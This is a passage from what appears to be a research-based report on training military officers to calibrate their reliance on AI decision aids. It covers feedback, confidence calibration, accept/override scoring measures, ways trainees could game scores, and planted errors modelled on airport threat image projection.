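Few researchers have given people feedback on AI advice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 74 studies from an earlier review. That review had found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The typical study had 30 cases, no practice and no feedback. Only 10 of the 74 gave participants the correct answers in any condition, and none compared people who received feedback with people who didn't.

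Berger and colleagues compared results across the studies. With feedback, people and AI together did 0.12 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone, and without it they did 0.17 worse. The margin of error for the difference between having feedback and not having it just includes zero. That difference was larger when the AI explained its answers. People and AI together then did 0.30 better with feedback and 0.31 worse without it. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

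One interpretation is that feedback lets people check whether an explanation is a sign that the AI is right. An officer might learn that the AI is usually right when it cites drone footage and often wrong when it cites intercepted messages. But the studies differed in many other ways, and only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both feedback and explanations. Researchers may also have been more likely to provide feedback in tasks that people could learn.

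Explanations probably have to be accurate for this to work. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people used explanations to predict what an AI would decide, and received feedback on 20 practice cases. When the explanations were fully correct, participants did better than chance by the seventh case and stayed above it. When the explanations were 85%, 70% or 55% correct, participants stayed near chance throughout practice, and the 70% and 55% groups also did no better than chance on the 20 test cases that followed. But predicting what an AI will decide is a different task from judging whether it is right, so the experiment can't show whether these people would have learned when to override it.

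In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), feedback did help people with a related skill, telling text written by a language model from text written by a person. Those who received feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't. Several people without feedback, but nobody with it, were consistently wrong, apparently because they had a mistaken idea of what AI writing looks like and nothing made them question it. An officer could similarly believe that her aid is weakest on terrain when it is actually weakest on timing, and override it on the wrong questions for years.

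People also failed to learn in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment with AI recommendations but no feedback. As a group, participants did not change how they used the recommendations over time. The paper proposes testing feedback on the correct answer, on the AI's accuracy, and on both the AI's recommendation and the person's own first judgment. Trainers would want to know which works, because an officer who learns only that the final decision was wrong can't tell whether to trust herself less or the AI less.

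### Training people's confidence in themselves

The experiments described so far taught people about the AI, but Ma and colleagues tried the forecasters' approach of calibrating people's confidence in their own judgment. They first compared three ways of doing this in a study where 241 people judged incomes from short profiles without any AI. In their later study with AI advice, better-calibrated people rejected correct advice less often but accepted wrong advice just as often.

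One group had to think of reasons why their answer might be wrong. A second group could bet on each answer. A third group started with 20 practice profiles. After judging each one, they saw the correct answer and whether they had been overconfident, underconfident or about right. They then saw a calibration graph much like the one Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave their participants. Thinking of reasons and getting feedback both improved calibration, but betting did not. People found thinking of reasons more mentally demanding, so Ma and colleagues chose feedback for the study with AI advice.

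In that study, 57 people received the feedback session and 60 did not. Everyone then judged 20 profiles, saw the answer and confidence of a statistical model that was right 75% of the time, and made a final decision. The trained group's confidence was closer to their accuracy. When their answer differed from the model's, they more often chose whichever answer had the higher confidence. Their final answers were more accurate than the untrained group's.

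It is hard to say how much of this gain came from better use of the AI. The trained group had seen the answers to 20 more profiles and was already more accurate than the untrained group before seeing the model's advice. Its accuracy was 78% without the advice, which brought no statistically significant improvement. The untrained group did only demonstration tasks to learn the procedure, so the study can't separate the effect of calibrating people's confidence from the effect of practising the task.

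Better first answers could also explain some or all of the fall in under-reliance, which Ma and colleagues measured from final answers alone. Suppose a woman ignores the model's advice and is right on 70% of the profiles that the model gets right, so her under-reliance is 30%. If practice raises her accuracy on those profiles to 80%, her under-reliance falls to 20%, though she still ignores the advice. Accuracy on the cases where the person and the model initially disagreed, which is a stricter measure, did not improve significantly.

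Going with the more confident party also leads to some errors. The trained group made fewer errors than the untrained group when the model was confident and right or unsure and wrong, but more when it was confident and wrong or unsure and right. That may be why over-reliance did not fall. However, each participant saw only about five wrong recommendations, so the study could easily have missed a modest improvement.

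Even when this model was unsure, it was right 60% of the time, so someone with no opinion of her own should have accepted all its advice, whatever its confidence. Overriding it made sense only for a person who had good reason to trust her own answer more. Li and Steyvers' participants faced the opposite situation, in which their own judgment was worthless and nearly all the useful information came from the AI's confidence. An officer has to judge both herself and the aid. Ma and colleagues suggest training both skills at once, which they call "dual calibration", but they haven't tested it.

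The two kinds of confidence may also be hard to keep separate. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own answers moves towards the confidence an AI displays, an effect it calls alignment.

An overconfident person benefits from working with an AI that expresses less confidence than she does, but becomes even more overconfident if the AI expresses more. An officer could leave calibration training with an accurate sense of her own ability and lose it after a few days of working with a confident AI. Trainers could check for this by asking for her answer and confidence before she sees each recommendation, then comparing her responses from the start and end of an exercise.

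In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) estimate that setting a person's self-confidence at the right level could improve the joint performance of people and AI by nearly 50%, by reducing both over-reliance and under-reliance. They base this estimate on experiments with 121 people and describe it as an upper bound, leaving later research to work out how to shape people's confidence in practice. The real training session that Ma and colleagues tested fell well short of that bound.

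### From short tasks to staff work

All of these tasks were short. Li and Steyvers' participants finished in minutes, and Jones and colleagues' had five conversations in one sitting. Neither study retested people, so nobody knows whether they would have remembered a week later what they had learned, or applied it to a different AI. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees kept some of their improvement for months, but they had learned about their own confidence, which changes less than software does.

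The experiments also used questions with certain answers. A researcher can show the correct answer to a physics question at once, but a recommendation to move the reserve north may look right for an hour and wrong by evening. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing. Jones and colleagues add that a real outcome can have many causes, so people may not be able to tell whether the AI's advice caused it.

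*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) gives some idea of what happens then. In its experiment, people played a simple naval game in which they commanded a carrier group with five aircraft. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use in defence and another recommended how many to use in attack. The player had 30 seconds to decide. Players saw a running score of the damage to each side and a final score at the end, but they weren't shown which decisions had caused the damage. Each person played two practice games and then six more.

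Players changed their approach more after bad games than after good ones, but they often changed the wrong thing. They failed to identify the decisions that had hurt them and tended to blame one of the two advisers whether or not it was responsible. Similarly, an officer who learns only the result of a battle might stop trusting the map-reading aid because the supply-tracking aid was wrong.

The analysis included only 26 players, all video gamers under 40. Parakh and Feigh didn't include a group that learned the effect of each decision immediately, so they can't show that the delay caused the confusion. They also used poorly trained advisers in the easy games and fully trained ones in the rest, so a player who correctly worked out that an adviser had given her bad advice in one game could still have been wrong to distrust the adviser in the next.

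Military trainees differ from these participants in ways that could make the training work better or worse for them. They know more about their subject, so they have better judgment to compare with the aid's, and they may care more about the result than students who earn course credit. But they also work in teams, under orders, and sometimes without sleep. The experiments make it reasonable to expect that officers who get prompt and certain answers will learn how much to trust a particular aid, and perhaps how well its confidence predicts its accuracy. They give much less reason to expect that the same officers will catch a rare error from an aid they have come to trust.

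## How to score a decision to accept or override

A trainer who wants officers to learn from practice with an AI aid has to score their decisions. Counting correct final decisions is not enough, because two trainees with the same count can need different advice.

Suppose trainees look at 100 images, each showing either a tank or a decoy, and say which it is. The trainers took the pictures, so they know the answers. For each image, the trainee answers, sees the AI aid's answer, and then makes a final decision. To keep the example simple, every trainee gives the same first answers.

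| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee right at first | 55 | 10 |
| Trainee wrong at first | 25 | 10 |

The aid is right on 80 images and the trainee on 65. Because there are only two possible answers, they disagree whenever exactly one is right, which happens on 35 images. The aid's recommendation is good on 25 of these and bad on 10. The aid and the trainee agree on the other 65 images, and the trainee keeps their answer.

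Diaz accepts every recommendation. Ellis accepts 20 of the 25 good ones and 5 of the 10 bad ones. Frost accepts all 25 good ones and none of the bad ones.

| Measure | Diaz | Ellis | Frost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions right | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| Reliance level | 100% | 71% | 71% |
| Good recommendations accepted | 25 of 25 | 20 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Bad recommendations overridden | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

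Diaz and Ellis have the same accuracy, although Diaz never overrides the aid and Ellis overrides it ten times. Ellis and Frost have the same reliance level, because both accept 25 of the 35 recommendations they disagree with, but Frost gets ten more images right. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme case. If an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, they could be right anywhere from 33% to 100% of the time, depending on which recommendations they follow. A trainee who accepts 25 of the 35 recommendations they disagree with could get anywhere from 70 to 90 images right.

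Experimenters still rely heavily on these two kinds of measure. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 16 of the 22 experiments reported the accuracy of final decisions, and 8 reported how often people's final decisions matched the AI's. Ellis and Frost both score 90% on the second measure, but in 65 of those 90 matches they had already given the same answer as the AI. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) leaves such cases out of its measures of appropriate reliance, because someone who already agrees with an AI hasn't clearly relied on it.

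The last two rows of the table are more useful. Schemmer and colleagues proposed these rates in 2023, calling the first relative AI reliance and the second relative self-reliance. Trainers need both, since a trainee can get a perfect score on the first by accepting all advice and on the second by overriding all of it. They also need the trainee's first answer to tell whether the trainee changed their mind.

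On average, people behave quite differently from Diaz. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 decisions about skin lesions, faked videos, news headlines and other subjects. People adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it correctly disagreed with them, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it wrongly disagreed. Someone who did the same with the tanks would get about 71 or 72 right, which is better than working alone but much worse than always accepting the AI's answer. The researchers concluded that people accept too little advice and are poor at telling good advice from bad.

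### Separating two kinds of loss

A trainee can accept too many or too few AI recommendations, or accept the right number but the wrong ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures these two errors separately. It compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both the person's answer and the AI's, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and chooses which to follow.

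| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Rational baseline, $R_0$ | The score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better |
| Rational benchmark, $R$ | The ideal decision-maker's expected score |
| Mis-reliant benchmark, $R_m$ | The ideal decision-maker's expected score if forced to accept as often as this person does |
| Behavioural performance, $B$ | The person's own score |

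They then define

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R_m}{R - R_0} \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R_m - B}{R - R_0}$$

Both are shares of the maximum gain from choosing between the two answers case by case. For the tanks, $R_0$ is 80. We assume for now that the ideal decision-maker can always tell who is right, which makes $R$ 90.

Diaz accepts every recommendation, and the most anyone can score that way is 80, so his $R_m$ is 80. His reliance loss is 10/10, or 100%, and his discrimination loss is zero. Ellis accepts 25 recommendations, and someone who accepted the best 25 would score 90, so his reliance loss is zero and his discrimination loss is 100%. Diaz needs to start overriding the aid, while Ellis already overrides it often enough but on the wrong images. Ellis still does better than chance, because someone who accepted 25 of the 35 at random would score about 76 on average.

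Guo and colleagues measure both losses in points scored rather than distance from the ideal reliance level, because a trainee can be far from that level without expecting a lower score. If the trainee and the aid were both guessing, for example, the trainee could accept all of the aid's advice or none of it and expect the same score.

### Why 90 may be out of reach

It may be impossible to score 90 except by luck. Frost's choices match the answers exactly, but the images may not contain enough information to make those choices. The ideal decision-maker knows the odds but not the answers.

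Suppose the only useful clue is whether an image was taken in daylight or at night.

| Disagreements | Number | AI right | Trainee right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight images | 23 | 21 | 2 |
| Night images | 12 | 4 | 8 |

The best rule is to accept the aid's answer in daylight and override it at night. This gets 29 of the 35 disagreements right, for a total of 84, which is then the rational benchmark. Always accepting scores only four points less, and Diaz still loses all four through his reliance level. An ideal decision-maker who had to accept 25 recommendations, as Ellis did, would accept all 23 in daylight and two at night, for an expected score of 83.3. So about one-sixth of Ellis's loss comes from accepting slightly too often, and five-sixths from accepting the wrong recommendations.

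Frost beat this benchmark by six points. She may have been lucky, or she may have noticed something besides the difference between day and night, such as the shape of the tracks. Trainers could find out which by giving her a few hundred more images.

In real experiments almost every case is different, so researchers can't look up how often the AI is right on identical cases. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate a range. For the upper end, they treat every outcome as if the person could have known it, which gives 90 here. They describe this as overfitting, because it counts chance results as a pattern someone could have learned. For the lower end, they group similar cases, find the best rule for each group, and check that it also works on data they held back. The figure of 84 comes from this kind of grouping, though trainers would still have to test the rule on new images.

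In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. A reanalysis showed that nearly all the loss came from poor discrimination, meaning that people struggled to tell which of the AI's answers to accept and which to override. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they led people to over-rely on the AI. People did accept its answers somewhat too often, but correcting that alone would have helped very little.

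In another reanalysed experiment, Lai and Tan had asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than people were that even the ideal decision-maker gained only slightly from also seeing people's answers. Trainees can't learn much about when to override an aid from practice cases where they can almost never improve on its answer.

### "Accept when right, override when wrong"

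Most researchers define appropriate reliance more simply, as accepting the AI's answer when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. This definition is easy to apply once the answers are known, but it gives some odd results. Frost made the best possible choice on all 35 disagreements. On ten other images, she and the aid made the same mistake, so her final answer matched a wrong recommendation. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, Frost would have over-relied on 10 of the aid's 20 wrong answers, even though those ten didn't change her mind.

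Guo and colleagues object that the definition can even lead a trainer to give the wrong advice. Suppose Ellis accepted 18 good recommendations instead of 20, and so got 78 images right. He would have done better by accepting everything, which suggests that he under-relies on the aid. But his final answer matched a wrong recommendation in 15 of his 22 errors, and he overrode a right one in only 7. A trainer who went by those counts would tell him to accept fewer recommendations.

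They also point out that the definition counts every mistake equally. Accepting a wrong answer that had a nearly even chance of being right is a much smaller error than accepting one that was probably wrong.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) adds that nobody can follow the definition when deciding. Suppose an AI makes the same prediction for two identical loan applications, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. Relying on the AI was "appropriate" for one and "inappropriate" for the other, although nobody could have told them apart. The paper proposes grading the strategy instead. A person relies appropriately if she accepts the AI's answer when she should expect it to do better than she would. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and she is right 60% of the time, she should accept its answer when she is unsure, even if it turns out to be wrong.

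In the tank example, a trainee who always accepted the AI's advice in daylight and overrode it at night would be using the best available strategy. The usual definition would still count six of those 35 decisions as mistakes, because a good decision can have a bad outcome. Trainers can avoid this by grading the trainee's pattern of decisions across many similar cases.

But to grade the strategy, someone has to decide what the trainee should have expected, and trainers might disagree about that. The aid's record on similar images is a reasonable starting point. Its overall record isn't enough, because trainers who relied on it alone would tell every trainee to copy Diaz.

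A trainee's final accuracy also depends on their own skill, as another of Fok and Weld's examples shows. Two people classify images with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations let them see when it is right, so both accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. Working alone, one is 80% accurate and the other 50%, so with the AI they reach 82% and 55%. They are equally good at using the AI, but the second needs more practice at classifying images.

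### Asking for a probability

A decision to accept reveals little about how likely a trainee thinks the aid is to be right. If wrongly accepting and wrongly overriding are equally bad, she should accept whether she puts that probability at 55% or 95%. Trainers can learn much more by also asking her for the probability before she finds out the answer, and scoring it with the Brier score.

The probability is also useful on the 65 images where she and the aid agree, because her final decision on those doesn't show how much she trusts the aid. The aid is right on only 55 of them, or 85%, so if she says 99% every time, her record will show that she is too easily reassured by agreement. She might then learn to look again at some of the images that she and the aid both misread.

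Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, a trainee does best by stating exactly what she believes. This depends on squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. If a trainer used the plain gap instead, a trainee who believes 60% would expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying 60% but only 0.40 for saying 100%. She would do best by always claiming to be certain, so the training would teach overconfidence.

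The score also rewards discrimination, meaning the ability to tell when the aid is more likely to be right. The aid is right in 71% of the 35 disagreements. A trainee who gives it a 71% chance of being right every time gets a Brier score of 0.20. One who gives it a 91% chance in daylight and 33% at night gets a better score of 0.13. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second takes into account that the aid is more reliable in daylight.

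### When one mistake costs more than the other

So far both kinds of mistake have been equally harmful. When they aren't, the threshold from the example of the two bridges applies. If the aid is right with probability $p$, accepting does $(1-p)C_a$ harm on average and overriding does $pC_o$, where $C_a$ is the harm of wrongly accepting and $C_o$ the harm of wrongly overriding. Accepting is therefore better only when $p$ is above $C_a/(C_a + C_o)$.

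How bad it is to wrongly accept or wrongly override the aid usually depends on what it recommends. Suppose leaving a real tank alone is four times as bad as wasting a missile on a decoy. If the trainee sees a tank and the aid labels it a decoy, wrongly accepting is the worse mistake, so she should accept only if she thinks the aid is more than 80% likely to be right. If she sees a decoy and the aid labels it a tank, wrongly overriding is worse, so she should accept if she thinks the aid is more than 20% likely to be right. A single threshold would therefore be wrong for at least one of the two kinds of recommendation.

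Weighting mistakes by the harm they do can also change which trainee did better. Suppose the aid's answer was "decoy" in all 35 disagreements, and count a wasted missile as one unit of harm. Diaz and Ellis were equally accurate, but Diaz's ten wrong acceptances did 40 units of harm, at four units each. Ellis's five wrong acceptances and five wrong overrides did 25.

| Policy on the 35 disagreements | Wrong acceptances | Wrong overrides | Harm |
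|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything (Diaz) | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Ellis's decisions | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Override everything | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Accept in daylight, override at night | 2 | 4 | 12 |

A trainee who overrode everything would also do less harm than Diaz, although the aid is right on 80 images and she is right on 65. When they disagree, the aid is right only 71% of the time, which is below the threshold. An officer who can't tell good recommendations from bad ones may therefore have good reason to override an aid that is more accurate than she is. If she looked only at its overall accuracy, she would accept its recommendations instead.

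*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) reaches a similar result using signal detection theory. The theory treats how well someone can tell targets from noise as separate from how much evidence she needs before she calls something a target. The best cutoff depends on how common targets are, how well she can tell them from noise, and the penalty for each kind of mistake. If trainers raise the penalty for wrong acceptances and a trainee starts accepting less often, she has responded correctly, and they shouldn't record this as a loss of trust in the aid. They have to tell her the penalties before she decides.

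### An interface that raised acceptance

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, ran an experiment in which accuracy alone would have been misleading. Each of 240 people judged whether the prices in 16 used-car listings were reasonable or too high. An AI advised them based on the photographs and written specifications. Three car experts had already decided the right answers, and the AI's advice matched them on 75% of the listings.

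The first group saw only the AI's overall verdict. The second also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, the third saw the overall verdict with an explanation, and the fourth saw all of this information.

| Version of the advice | Final decisions right | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 61.8% | 67.8% | 43.8% |
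| Separate verdicts and explanations | 66.9% | 77.4% | 35.4% |

The researchers use "appropriate reliance" to mean the share of final decisions that were right, and the fuller display raised that share. But people who saw the fuller display followed more of both the right and the wrong advice. They followed right advice 12.8 percentage points more often than wrong advice, compared with 11.6 points for people who saw the plain version, so they were hardly any better at telling the two apart. They got more answers right because they agreed with the AI more often and it was usually right. Both groups would still have done better by following the AI's advice every time.

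Seeing the AI's separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications made a difference only when the two matched. People who saw matching verdicts followed right advice 80.0% of the time, compared with 70.8% when the verdicts were hidden, but they overrode wrong advice only 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5%. A match was no reason for more confidence, because the researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its verdicts matched.

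A military aid could have the same effect by citing drone images and intercepted messages as support for its conclusion. An officer might take these as two independent confirmations, even though one model interpreted both and may have made the same mistake twice.

There is less evidence on wrong advice than on right advice, since each person saw only about four wrong verdicts. The differences among the four groups in how often people overrode wrong advice were not statistically significant. Mishra and colleagues also didn't record what people thought before they saw the AI's verdict, so some who "followed" it may already have agreed with it. They gave no feedback either, so people couldn't discover that matching verdicts meant nothing.

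*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar trade-off using people's first answers. People who saw explanations with examples accepted more correct advice than those who saw explanations based on features of the case, but they kept their own correct answers less often than people who saw no explanation. Trainers who judged either display only by how much correct advice people accepted would have thought it an improvement and missed that people gave up their own correct answers more often.

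### A feedback sheet

After the exercise, Ellis could get a sheet like this one. It assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally serious, and the stated probabilities are invented.

**Your own answers: 65 right. The AI's answers: 80 right. Your final decisions: 80 right.**

| When you and the AI disagreed | Daylight | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 23 | 12 |
| AI answers you accepted | 18 | 7 |
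| Right AI answers you overrode | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong AI answers you accepted | 1 | 4 |
| Your average estimate that the AI was right | 75% | 65% |
| How often it was right | 91% | 33% |
| Decisions that went against your own estimate | 3 | 1 |

**Next time: trust the AI more in daylight and less at night.**

His overall reliance level hides the problem, because he accepts the aid's answers too rarely in daylight and too often at night. The last row of the table shows that he overrode an answer he thought was probably right, or accepted one he thought was probably wrong, on only four of the 35 images. He mostly acted on what he believed, so he needs better estimates of when the aid is right. A trainee who made good estimates but often acted against them would need different help, perhaps with the fear of being blamed for overriding a machine.

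The sheet doesn't include his Brier score. The trainers should keep a record of it, but he couldn't tell from a single average what to change. The tournament forecasters may have had the same problem with their scores.

He also shouldn't draw firm conclusions from the night column. The aid was right on four of 12 night images, so its true accuracy on such images could easily be anywhere from about 15% to 60%. Trainers could add the whole class's results, or test the aid on several hundred night images beforehand and print that figure next to his. The sheet is only as accurate as the answers used to score it, which is a serious problem when an umpire decides those answers.

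### How trainees could game it

A trainee could raise his score by manipulating his first answers. Suppose Ellis finds 20 easy images on which he and the aid are both right. If he deliberately enters the wrong answer first and then switches, his rate of accepting good recommendations rises from 20 of 25 (80%) to 40 of 45 (89%), although he has learned nothing. He could also hurry through his first answers and rely on the aid. Trainers could discourage both by giving as much credit for the first answer as for the final one.

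If trainers reward final accuracy alone, a trainee can score well with little effort by copying Diaz. She can also override everything and catch all ten of the aid's mistakes, if that is what trainers reward. Trainers can remove most of the benefit of these tricks by counting both rates, or by adding up the harm from both kinds of mistake.

She could also do what Ames did with rain and give the aid's usual success rate as her probability every time. Trainers could subtract the score anyone would get this way and give credit only for the improvement.

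Prizes can also tempt trainees to misreport their confidence, because a proper scoring rule makes honesty best for a trainee's expected score but not for her chance of coming first. Suppose she believes on the last image that the aid is 70% likely to be right, and she needs a score below 0.05 on it to win. Saying 70% would score 0.09 at best, so she can't win that way, but saying 100% gives her a 70% chance of scoring zero and winning. A pass mark can create the same temptation for someone just short of it. Trainers who want honest probabilities should avoid ranking the class by Brier score, or give credit in proportion to the score so that a small improvement always earns a small reward.

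## Planted errors and the error rate trainees learn

The trainees who judged tanks and decoys had plenty of mistakes to learn from, because the aid was wrong on 20 of their 100 images. An aid worth using in a headquarters may be wrong much less often. If it is wrong 2% of the time, a trainee who works through 50 recommendations has a 36% chance ($0.98^{50}$) of seeing no errors. She would need 149 recommendations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, and 750 to see an average of 15.

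Trainers can plant errors by deliberately adding wrong recommendations to the exercise. If they make 30% of the recommendations wrong, a trainee will see about 15 errors in 50 cases and can start to learn what they look like. But she will also come to falsely believe that the aid is wrong nearly a third of the time.

Suppose she notices that the aid is often wrong when it relies on a single source. This warning sign appears in 80% of its wrong recommendations and 10% of its right ones, both in training and in service. The table assumes each question has two possible answers, so overriding a right recommendation always produces a mistake.

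| Per 1,000 recommendations | Training (30% wrong) | Service (2% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with the warning sign | 240 | 16 |
| Right, with the warning sign | 70 | 98 |
| Chance that a recommendation with the sign is wrong | 77% | 14% |
| Mistakes if she accepts everything | 300 | 20 |
| Mistakes if she overrides whenever she sees the sign | 130 | 102 |

Overriding the AI whenever she sees the sign cuts the trainee's mistakes by more than half in training, but in service it gives her five times as many mistakes as accepting all the AI's advice. The sign does help identify errors, but she learned to use it in training, where errors were more common than they are in service.

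She can correct for this using odds, the chance that a recommendation is wrong divided by the chance that it is right:

$$\text{odds of error, given the sign} = \frac{0.8}{0.1} \times \text{odds of error overall}$$

The first factor is the same in both settings. The overall odds of an error are 30:70 in training and 2:98 in service, which is 21 times lower, so she should divide any odds she learned in training by 21. When the sign is present, the odds of an error fall from 240:70 to 16:98. A recommendation that she would have thought 90% likely to be wrong in training is only 30% likely to be wrong in service, and one that she would have thought 50% likely to be wrong is less than 5% likely to be.

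An officer who doesn't make this correction is in effect treating a wrong acceptance as 21 times as harmful as a wrong override. That ratio might suit a few decisions, but trainers should choose it deliberately. At the 2% error rate, overriding the AI on the sign alone makes sense only if a wrong acceptance is more than about six times as harmful. For most decisions, she would do better to treat the sign as a reason to check. Checking the 114 recommendations that carry it would give her a chance to catch 16 of the 20 errors.

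### Searching for rare targets

Most of the evidence on rare errors comes from visual search, in which people look for something like a weapon in an X-ray image. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) compared common and rare targets in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare, as Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) report in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*.

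One explanation is that people try to make about as many misses as false alarms (*False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search*, 2012). If 20 of 1,000 images contain a target and a searcher makes eight errors of each kind, she misses 40% of the targets but raises a false alarm on fewer than 1% of the other images. An officer who tried to make about as many wrong acceptances as wrong overrides would similarly miss a large share of a good aid's errors.

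*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one, but they were no worse at telling targets from other things. Feedback after every image made this shift larger, probably because it kept confirming that there was nothing to find. The review may overstate the shift, since smaller studies reported larger shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

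If the same thing happens with AI advice, officers who are scored on every decision, with errors appearing only as often as the aid naturally makes them, will learn to accept nearly everything. That is often the right lesson when the aid is correct 98% of the time, but it is dangerous when a single wrong acceptance could lose a battle.

Officers could also make the opposite mistake after training. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people began to include borderline items they would earlier have left out. An officer who saw advice that was wrong 30% of the time in training and 2% of the time in service, where she seldom learns whether it was right, might likewise start to see errors in sound advice. This is only a possibility, because researchers haven't reliably found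 the effect in visual search.

### Why planted targets help

Wolfe's group later tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including slowing them down and having them work in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one raised detection. That method inserted short bursts with common targets and feedback between longer stretches with rare targets and no feedback. It also increased false alarms.

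Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets work as well spread out as they do in a single burst. They had 102 students look for a letter T among L shapes. In 250 ordinary trials, a T appeared 10% of the time and nobody received feedback. Some students also had a burst of 50 extra trials in the middle, half of them with a T. Others had 50 extra trials, all with a T, scattered throughout. After each extra trial, the screen showed whether there had been a T and where. Both methods helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, with no clear difference between the methods.

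In a second experiment, students searched for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were Ts, students found more of the ordinary Ts but no more of the Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment helped explain this: students looked first at shapes resembling the target that the researchers had planted most often. By analogy, officers who practise on planted map-reading errors may get no better at noticing supply errors, and could even look for them less.

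The fourth experiment tested whether feedback mattered. All 81 students completed one block with planted targets and one without, but only about half received feedback on the planted ones. Students found 74.4% of the ordinary targets in the block with planted ones, compared with 68.7% in the block without them. The gain was not significantly larger with feedback. Becker and colleagues concluded that planted targets mainly help by making people think targets are more common, but they recommend feedback so that people notice the ones they missed.

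In visual search, planting errors seems to work mostly because it teaches people a false error rate, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use planted errors to teach officers when to rely on AI. False alarms among Becker's students stayed below 2%, because a T is unmistakable once someone has seen it. But a sound AI recommendation can look wrong even after an officer has studied it, so a trainee who expects many errors will probably override more good advice. The false alarms in Wolfe's baggage task are a better guide to that risk than those in Becker's letter task.

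### Planted threats at airports

The closest practice to planting errors is threat image projection, which airports have used for years. It adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fictional. If it was, she inspects the bag again without the added image.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that airports typically add these images to between 1% and 4% of bags. The European airport they studied added them to 2.9%. They analysed about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. Screeners who found more of the planted threats also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. So results on planted cases can predict how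 people will do on real ones.

Buser and colleagues also worked out how many planted threats an airport needs to measure a screener's performance. About 100 gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. They consider this enough for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when the result has consequences for the screener. Reaching 0.8 would take about 170 planted threats, and reaching 0.9 about 390, according to the formula they tested.

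A screener sees thousands of bags, so even a 2.9% rate soon produces 100 planted threats. At that rate, an officer who makes 40 scored decisions per exercise would see about one planted error per exercise and need 86 exercises to see 100. At 30%, she would need eight or nine. Trainers therefore can't avoid teaching a false error rate by copying the airports' low rate, unless officers get far more practice than exercises now seem likely to provide.

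It is less clear how much the planted images improve detection. Becker and colleagues cite research showing that detection rose in airports that adopted the system compared with those that hadn't, and that screeners found the work more engaging. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and outside researchers can't easily check because performance data from the system are classified. Other safeguards may also work at least as well. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that breast screening with planted cases was no more sensitive than having two people examine each image. A headquarters could have a second officer check the recommendations that matter most.

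Airports can reasonably exaggerate how common threats are, because searching an innocent passenger's bag takes a few minutes and missing a bomb could kill hundreds. Exaggerating how often an aid is wrong is riskier, because an officer who wrongly overrides it may leave a bridge undefended. Airports can also plant false threat images during real screening, since the system removes them within seconds. Planting false recommendations in a real operation would be reckless, so officers would have to practise on them in exercises.

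### Planted failures in automated aids

Experimenters have also planted failures in the training of people who use automated aids. In Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some of them saw the aid fail to raise alarms. The researchers just warned the others that failures might occur.

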